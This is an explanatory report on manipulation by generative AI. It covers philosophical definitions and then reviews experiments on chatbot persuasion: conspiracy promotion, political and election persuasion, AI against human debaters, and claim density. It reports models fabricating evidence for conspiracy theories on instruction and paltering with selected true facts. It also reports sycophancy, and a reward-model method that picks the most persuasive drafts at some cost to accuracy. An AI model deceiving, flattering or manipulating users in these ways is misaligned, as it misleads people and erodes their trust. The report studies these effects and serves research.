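# Manipulation through language by generative AI: where it comes from and how beliefs spread

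## What manipulation is, and how a language model comes to influence anyone

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and a chatbot lets people talk with one. People use chatbots to look things up, get advice and argue about politics, and experiments have shown that a few minutes of conversation can change what someone believes. Some of this influence is ordinary and welcome, but some is manipulation, which philosophers have been trying to define since at least the 1970s without agreeing.

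In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant wrote that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the white trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour, and rated their confidence in this at 49%. The participant then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue that the theory was true. GPT-4o endorsed the claim and made up evidence for it. The participant's messages went from tentative worry to a call to stand up to people in power, and their confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then disclosed that the chatbot had misled the participant, and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, after which the participant's confidence was 10%.

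The researchers picked this participant as an illustration, and the average participant in the same condition moved 11.9 points. Most people would call the chemtrails pitch manipulation, but not the correction. Yet the same model produced both, and the correction moved this participant further (89 points down, against 50 up). So neither the size of the change nor the fact that a machine wrote the words can be what makes the pitch manipulation.

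### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication, whether honestly or dishonestly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term in this broad sense in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. It includes dishonest persuasion as well as rational persuasion, which works by honest reasons that the person can inspect and reject. It excludes coercion, which works by threats that the person can't reasonably resist.

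Deception means causing someone to believe something false in pursuit of some aim other than the truth. Manipulation is broader and covers influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting them or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether it must be intentional. El-Sayed and colleagues count an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change what people think or do, works through misrepresentation or through people's biases and mental shortcuts, and is likely to make their decisions worse.

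This report uses the term "manipulation" rather than "deception" because some manipulation contains no falsehood. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines a digital health assistant that looks up a user's recent purchases and says they should be ashamed of the meal they just ordered. The purchase is real, so the message need not contain anything untrue. If anything is wrong with the message, it is the use of shame.

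True statements can also deceive. In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote the conspiracy theories using only accurate and truthful arguments. A second language model with live web access gave its claims an average accuracy score of 85.6 out of 100. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.55 points, although about nine in ten of the theories were false by the same kind of check. The model could no longer invent evidence, but it could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context, which the researchers call paltering. An honest reason therefore has to be more than a true statement, and a fact-checker can approve every line of a reply and still miss the problem.

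Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session, and they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. So it is probably more useful to ask which parts of a reply influenced the person than to label the whole conversation.

### Does manipulation bypass reason?

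One popular idea is that manipulation gets its results without the person's reasoning taking part. Robert Noggle examines it in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026. The appeal is obvious enough. Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so presumably it leaves reason out. The model case is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes you buy a drink. (Noggle doubts that such advertising works anything like that well.)

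Taken strictly, the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning excludes too much. Guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation, yet neither stops people from deliberating. The participant in the chemtrails conversation, judging from the messages, also seems to have been thinking about the evidence, but the evidence was fake. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, then lying to someone who reasons from the false premises doesn't count, which is an odd result for a theory of manipulation.

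Philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a milder version, in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits the chemtrails case well, since the participant could not see the instruction behind the replies. It fits nagging and peer pressure badly, because everybody knows what is going on. Klenk adds a difficulty particular to AI, which is that it is unclear whether the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the text was produced has to be hidden. If hiding the last of these is enough, then all unlabelled AI text is manipulative, even an accurate train timetable.

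The bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, took a different route and divided up the territory. She distinguishes two kinds of what she calls nonargumentative influence:

- Reason-bypassing influence goes round a person's reasoning and often round their awareness. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate, because patients then consent more readily, is using it. Default options and subconscious cues belong here as well.
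- Reason-countering influence pushes against a person's reasoning by stirring up emotions, desires or social pressure. The person is often quite aware that it is happening.

Similar influences can fall on either side of this division. Telling someone that 86% of people wear seat belts may prime them without their noticing, while a boss who declares a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers applies pressure that everyone can feel. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow the division to classify manipulation, a word Blumenthal-Barby had deliberately dropped. She thought bioethicists were applying it too broadly (to a professor's offer of extra credit, for example), and she wanted to describe an influence before judging it.

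Blumenthal-Barby's main example, vivid pictures of the effects of smoking on cigarette packets, is also the standard counterexample to the loosest form of the bypassing idea, on which any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation counts as manipulation. The pictures work through fear and may teach a smoker nothing new, but it is far from obvious that they manipulate anybody, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. The same is true of dressing up for a job interview. The pictures are not a counterexample to the version on which manipulation must be hidden, because, as Blumenthal-Barby says, they work in an obvious way, unlike the surgeon's choice of statistic. She also guesses that most people would accept having their decision shaped like this, but she cites no survey.

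A defender of the theory could reply that fear of lung disease is reasonable, and that fitting emotions should count as part of reason. But the defender would then have to explain which emotional appeals are fitting, which is more or less the question the theory was supposed to answer.

The rival accounts also have gaps. Trickery accounts say that a manipulator gets people to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or guilt they have no cause to feel. This fits the chemtrails case but leaves out nagging, which pressure accounts cover, though they leave out lies. Joining the two with an "or" covers nearly everything but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that manipulation has a definition. Massimo Renzo's account is perhaps the most helpful for chatbots. He says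 that a manipulator exploits a person's reasoning so that the person responds badly to the reasons they have.

Klenk notes that the choice of definition determines what designers look for. A company that tests its chatbot only for hidden influence would pass the health assistant that shames people about lunch, while one that tests for every non-rational influence would have to fail a chatbot for a sympathetic tone.

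### From training text to a chatbot's reply

Several steps lie between the people who wrote a model's training text and the person who reads its reply, and different people control those steps.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method, in which a developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, takes text on the scale of the web and trains the model to predict the next word. Given "the white trails behind aircraft are", the model assigns a probability to each word that might follow, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the word the author wrote becomes more probable. Writers control what they write, but they mostly have no say in whether the developer includes it, or in what proportion.

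The model then goes through post-training, which turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions in a certain manner. In one common method, people judge sample answers, the developer trains a second model (a reward model) to imitate their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer controls this step but doesn't always get what it wanted. Kenton and colleagues use the term "misspecification" for the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer actually put in place. For instance, a developer who rewards answers that people like may end up with sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

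Post-training can matter a good deal for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for political positions with adults in the UK. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 percentage points, and the March 2025 version moved it by 11.76. The researchers take the two versions to be the same size but with different post-training. OpenAI had not published what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which change made the newer version more persuasive.

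Then the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the trained model in a product, campaign or service, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user usually never sees. Developer and deployer can be the same company, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers played the deployer, and the wording of their prompt made a large difference to the effect on belief. When they told standard GPT-4o to promote the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points. When they also told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by the 4.55 points mentioned above. The two groups signed up for separate studies, so the comparison is a little rough. Part of the difference arose because the model did not always follow its instructions. In 14.8% of conversations it did not argue for the conspiracy, and often it began by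 setting out accurate information and ended up arguing the other side.

But a deployer can only work with the model the developer has built. Costello and colleagues also instructed four then-current models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, xAI's Grok 4 in 94%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 21.4%. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief among the people who talked to it fell by 14 points.

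The user comes last and shapes the model's replies throughout the conversation. The chemtrails participant chose the topic and reacted to each reply, and the model used each reaction in writing its next reply. Users can also give instructions, and someone who asks a chatbot to write a misleading post for others to read is doing roughly what a deployer does.

The model computes its reply from all this one word at a time, adding each word to the text from which it predicts the next. The system prompt, the user's messages and both rounds of training affect every word, so it is hard to tell from a bad sentence who is at fault. When the model made up evidence about chemtrails, it drew on a pattern of talk that people had put on the web, and its post-training did not stop it. It was also following an instruction from researchers, on a subject the participant had brought up. To find out how much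 any one step contributes, researchers have to change that step while keeping the others the same, and they need a way to measure the result.

### How researchers measure a change of belief

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's influence by having people rate a belief from 0 to 100, talk to the chatbot, and rate the belief again. Ratings can also change without persuasion, because people think about the question a bit more or don't put the slider in the same place twice. So researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that has no persuasive conversation, and compare the two groups.

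In an invented example, 200 residents of a town rate how strongly they believe that a new bus lane will shorten journeys. Researchers split them at random into two groups of 100. A chatbot argues for the bus lane to one group and chats about recipes with the other.

| Group (invented figures) | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the bus lane | 48 | 60 | +12 |
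| Chatbot chats about recipes | 48 | 51 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is the average after the persuasive conversation minus the control group's average, 60 − 51 = 9 points. Reporting the full 12-point rise would wrongly attribute 3 points of drift to the chatbot. The average also doesn't show how the change is spread across people. A 12-point rise could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that 30 out of 100 people moved 40 points and the rest didn't move.

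For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and assigned 60% of them to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. The other 40% discussed a neutral topic with it. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Participants' ratings ten days and two months later did not differ significantly from those they gave straight after the conversation.

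The chemtrails experiments had no such control group. Their figures are before-and-after changes, which the researchers justify by citing earlier studies in which people who chatted about unrelated topics hardly changed their beliefs. This is reasonable, since belief in the control group fell by about 1% in the first 2024 experiment, but the 11.9 points from the chemtrails experiments and the 11.76 points from the UK study are not quite comparable.

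A belief rating can't show what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions, and in their second study the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But of the eight persuasion strategies they compared, the one that relied on facts about the issue ranked first for increasing stated support and last for increasing signing. Across all eight, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies.

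GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against them. These effects are about the same size, but they don't show whether the influence was fair. People may have weighed what they read and been fooled, or accepted it without weighing it much, and the ratings don't distinguish the two. Different experiments are needed to test whether fluent text bypasses people's judgement or mostly gives them something to judge. Where manipulation originates is a separate question. It seems easy to answer for the chemtrails pitch, because the researchers wrote the instruction. In most conversations, nobody has told the chatbot to mislead anyone. If it does so anyway, the source could be the text it learned from, the developer's training, the deployer's prompt, the user's own messages or the system itself.

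## How a conversation with a chatbot changes a belief

In an unusually large 2025 study of political persuasion in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues examined what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 76,977 adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges with the chatbot, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes, so most people seem to have been willing to continue.

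Much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message that a model had written. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than such a message did, and conversation with OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points (52%) further, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of what the conversation did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which reports two smaller American studies, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

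### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions, and assigned participants to the different versions at random.

| What changed | Comparison | Change in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 |
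| Reward model picks the replies | Open models, with and without it | +2.32 |
| Reward model picks the replies | Commercial models, with and without it | +0.63 |
| Prompt | Instruction to use facts and evidence against a basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the user | +0.43 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, gaining 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. On this trend, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 points. The trend was clearest among models that the researchers had post-trained themselves in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain per tenfold increase was 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), so there may have been no gain at all. GPT-4.5, for instance, moved opinion by 10.51 points, less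 than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, although outsiders estimate that it took several times as much computation to train.

The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in scale. The researchers also did their own post-training for persuasion. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this made almost no difference (+0.26 points, not statistically significant).

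Their second method worked much better. They took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's view had shifted, and trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be at a given point in a conversation. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies for each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Without any change to the chatbot itself, this raised the persuasive effect of a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without a big budget could therefore build a strongly persuasive chatbot if it had a large stock of past conversations to train the reward model on. The method helped commercial models less, and the researchers suspect that those models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

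Changing the prompt produced a similar gain with less effort. The researchers wrote eight prompts, most based on a theory of persuasion, and gave the model one at random in each conversation. The basic prompt, which only instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.34 points. A prompt to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Two well-regarded techniques did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing.

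Personalisation made surprisingly little difference, given the common fear that AI will find the one argument that works on each of us. The researchers tried giving the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, training it on conversations with personal details, and letting the reward model use details such as age and party when it chose replies. None of these methods added as much as 1 point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages. One possible explanation is that people tell the chatbot what they think as they talk, so giving it information about them beforehand adds little. The researchers tested only a few personal details in a single short chat, so the finding may not apply to a chatbot that has gathered information about someone for a year.

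To estimate the combined effect of all the levers, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. In those conversations, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. The chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

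### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

The best predictor of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found was claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to pick out the claims, 466,769 in all, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, both the counts (correlation 0.87) and the ratings (0.84) agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

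Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive mostly also made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

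Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects the reason is that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up. This seems plausible, because there is only so much good evidence for a given transport policy, and a model that has used it up can still produce sentences that look like evidence. The information prompt asked for high-quality facts, but the model had no reliable way to check that its facts met that standard. The researchers trained the reward model only to predict persuasion, so participants saw the draft it rated most persuasive out of 12, even if that draft contained an invented statistic.

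On this account, the falsehoods are a by-product of quantity and aren't what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. This is limited evidence, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants weren't reading many more falsehoods. The comparison across all the study's conditions is more convincing. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Training on past conversations, the method that failed to increase persuasion, also made the open models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. So accuracy and persuasion don't always trade off, although the methods that increased persuasion most also made models less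 accurate.

The conspiracy experiments seem to show the opposite, since GPT-4o lost more than half its persuasive effect when it was instructed to use only accurate arguments. But most of those theories were false, so they had little true evidence to support them. A political position usually has some real evidence behind it, so a chatbot can make more arguments for it without inventing evidence.

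### AI against human persuaders

If facts persuade people, a machine that can write 300 words in a second should have an advantage over a person typing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against several groups of human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI used the information prompt from the 2025 study.

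The researchers tried hard to make the human side of the comparison strong. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their career.

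| Human persuaders | Effect against control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in the same study. On that basis the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

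Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated the individual effect of each debater and ordinary person who did the persuading in the first two studies, and none exceeded the AI's average.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

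Slowing the AI down did close the gap. At full speed it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater before each message and aim for 51 words. Models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the running average back to 51. For example, if a model had averaged 57 words by the halfway point, its new target would be 45.

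The slowed AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed AI. Its conversations had as many turns as the full-speed AI's, so their length doesn't explain its loss of influence. But it made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the full-speed AI. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat. They also found it more human than the full-speed AI.

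The contest suited the AI in some ways. The human persuaders had to type, whereas debaters normally speak and canvassers normally talk to people in person. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the humans couldn't use prepared paragraphs. The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A doctor or an old friend might do much better, but the study didn't test this.

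### What an extra claim is worth

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim went with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The full-speed AI of 2026 made 25 more claims per conversation than the slowed one, so the 2025 figure predicts a difference of

25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points.

The actual difference was 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the 2025 prediction, because the intervals don't overlap. The 2025 interval implies a difference of 5.8 to 9.5 points, and the 2026 interval is 2.8 to 5.5 points.

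Diminishing returns would explain this. The first few facts about a policy may be new to someone, but the thirtieth probably repeats an earlier point or arrives when the reader has stopped paying attention. Suppose each doubling of the number of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 4.2 ÷ 1.6, or roughly 2.6 points. Each extra claim would then add 0.43 points between 6 and 12 claims, 0.22 between 12 and 24, and 0.11 between 24 and 48. The 2025 slope of 0.30 falls between the first two figures, and since the average conversation in that study had 5.6 claims, most of its evidence comes from the low end of the range.

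A curve drawn through two points proves very little, but in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a curve of the same general shape to 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. The two studies also used different models and issues, and either difference could explain part of the discrepancy.

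Diminishing returns matter because newer models seem to make more claims in response to the same prompt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment that reused the 2025 persuasion prompt with a newer model and found 2.01 claims per message, against 0.70 across the 2025 study. The newer model is the obvious explanation, though the experiment did not compare models directly. If the curve is right, this increase would make messages a good deal more persuasive, and tripling the number of claims again would add no more persuasion than the first tripling did.

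### Do the claims cause the change?

Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, they can be confident that the information prompt changes people's minds more than the basic prompt does. They can be less confident that the claims cause the difference, because a model that has to supply evidence may also write longer messages, ask fewer questions and sound more knowledgeable. If sounding knowledgeable were the only cause, the number of claims would still rise and fall with persuasion.

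The high correlations are between group averages, which hide most of the differences between people. In the 2025 study, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the eight prompts was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The 2026 study provides better evidence, because the number of claims predicted persuasion more strongly than the number of words when both were in the same statistical model. Slowing the AI comes closer to a direct experiment, but it reduced the number of claims, the length of the messages and the speed of the replies together.

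The claim-density account doesn't fully explain the debaters' results. If 1.6 extra claims per conversation were a 54% increase, the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12. By the doubling rule above, it should have beaten the coached debaters by around 3.6 points, yet the two were equally persuasive. So each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or tied them to what the other person had just said. The number of claims explains a lot of the AI's advantage over people, but other things also make a conversation persuasive.

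A more direct test is to remove the facts from the chatbot's arguments, as Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), a set of experiments around real elections. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 people in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot was instructed to be respectful, keep to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

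The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Published accounts differ on the pro-Trump chatbot's effect. Waldron gives 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The effects were much larger in the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), at about 10 points among voters who had favoured the other side, perhaps because Americans had already heard more about Trump and Harris. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one voter in ten in Canada and Poland switched from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

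The researchers also ran a version in Canada and Poland in which the chatbot could not use facts and data. Science in Poland reports that the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. A 78% drop would reduce a 10-point effect to about 2 points. In the American experiment, chatbots were also more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than the candidate's personality.

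This is probably the best evidence that facts help persuade people. But telling a chatbot not to use facts can change other things about its messages too. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, a chatbot told not to use facts still made about 7 claims per conversation, against 33 for one told to give just the facts. It also wrote about 500 fewer words, and its prompt ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations. A chatbot that can neither cite evidence nor reason might be unpersuasive simply because it has little left to say. Researchers haven't yet isolated the effect of adding a single claim while keeping the rest of the message the same.

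The chatbots in the election experiments sometimes made false claims, even though they were instructed to keep to the facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates. An AI model checked the claims and could have leaned left, but Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Czarnek thinks the models are reproducing an imbalance in the information that people share.

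Even if claims do cause the change, Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of three explanations is right. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might not weigh the claims, and instead take a long list as a sign that the case must be strong. If the claims are honest, the first two are fairly close to rational persuasion. The third looks more like bypassing people's judgement, and it would work just as well with false claims. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people seldom seemed to notice which were false. These findings fit the third explanation, but they also fit people who weigh each claim carefully and have no way to check it.

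### Where the effect gives out

Most of the change in people's opinions fades. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the American election experiment at about a third. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people who had talked to AI or human persuaders 5 to 10 months earlier rate their opinions again. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

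The 1.9-point effect is small, but it comes from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, held more than five months earlier in many cases. Its persistence is also evidence against the idea that participants only told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since that kind of politeness shouldn't last until the following autumn. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', as it might have if people had read its long messages without thinking about them. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

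Unlike the political studies, the 2024 conspiracy study found no significant fading of the effect after two months. This may be because it dealt with beliefs about past events, while the political studies dealt with opinions about policies and candidates, which people keep hearing new arguments about in the news and in conversation. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A changed opinion also doesn't always lead to action. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the fact-based strategy raised signing rates by 16.2 percentage points, the least of any strategy, while a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7. Groups whose participants felt they had learned more also changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose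 mostly among people who already had. A long list of facts seems to help mainly with winning people over, rather than with getting supporters to act.

Facts about what an action will achieve may, however, persuade people to take it. In the last of the 2026 contests with humans, AI and professional canvassers asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would do. It raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI higher on every kind of influence they were asked about, from stirring emotions to helping them plan how to give, so the facts may not explain the whole effect. About four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants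 another £1 and the same choice, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

All these experiments paid people to take part. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University who was not involved in the election studies, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment. That difficulty is a good reason to doubt that a campaign's own chatbot could move an electorate by 10 points. It applies less to general-purpose chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics.

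## Whether fluent text gets past people's judgement

A chatbot can write a confident, well-organised paragraph on almost any subject in a second or two, whether or not it has anything true to say. Many people worry that readers accept such writing without judging it, which would make it a case of what Blumenthal-Barby calls reason-bypassing influence. The worry runs together three claims, and different experiments bear on each:

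- People mistake ease of reading for truth.
- People stop checking once a chatbot has supplied an answer.
- People can't tell good claims from bad ones when the claims come in a fast stream.

Any of these could be true without the others. Someone who reads every line with suspicion may still not know enough to spot an invented statistic, and a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer to finish early may have no opinion about whether it is right.

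### Ease of reading and the two routes to persuasion

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information, and people seem to use it as a clue to truth. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to read. People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and the usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in.

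People in such experiments are often guessing, so a slight feeling of ease can change their answer. An argument with a chatbot about immigration is different, because people come to it with an opinion and the chatbot gives them reasons to change it. For arguments like that, psychologists often use the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980 and which describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments seem good. On the peripheral route, they rely on a shortcut, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. People are more likely to take the central route when the issue matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to think about it. Most real cases fall between the two routes.

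In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a compulsory final exam. Students who thought the exam would be introduced long after they had left agreed more when they read nine arguments than when they read three, even if the arguments were weak. Students who thought they might have to sit the exam were persuaded by the extra arguments only if they were strong.

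That result matters for chatbots, which persuade more when they make more claims, because a longer list would sway both people who count the claims and people who weigh them. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the quality of the arguments makes a difference and whether the change in opinion lasts, since the model predicts that opinions last longer when people have thought about the arguments. But "quality" here means how good the arguments seem to the reader. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by trying them out on other students and keeping those that prompted favourable thoughts. A well-made false argument would pass that test, so people can think carefully about an argument and still reach a false conclusion.

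### Does polish do the persuading?

If people mistook a confident tone for truth, the most confident chatbot should persuade them most. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested this on 304 Americans. Participants used a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading a short AI response. The researchers varied how much detail the response gave (sources, facts and statistics) and its tone, from hedged to certain.

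Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted people's ratings towards the AI's position, but they led fewer people to change sides. A surprising number of participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. Careless reading can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence as well as increase it.

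A hedged sentence can be as easy to read as a blunt one, so tone is different from fluency. Better evidence about fluency comes from an AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down in 2026. It presumably wrote as fluently as the full-speed AI, but its messages were much shorter and it lost nearly a third of its persuasive effect. Chatbots barred from using facts also persuade much less, though there is no obvious reason they would write less fluently.

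Fluent wording probably doesn't account for most of the chatbots' persuasive effect, though it may account for some. Every chatbot in these experiments wrote fluently, so comparing them can't show how much fluency adds. The obvious test would be to compare the effects of the same claims in smooth and clumsy wording, but none of these experiments did that.

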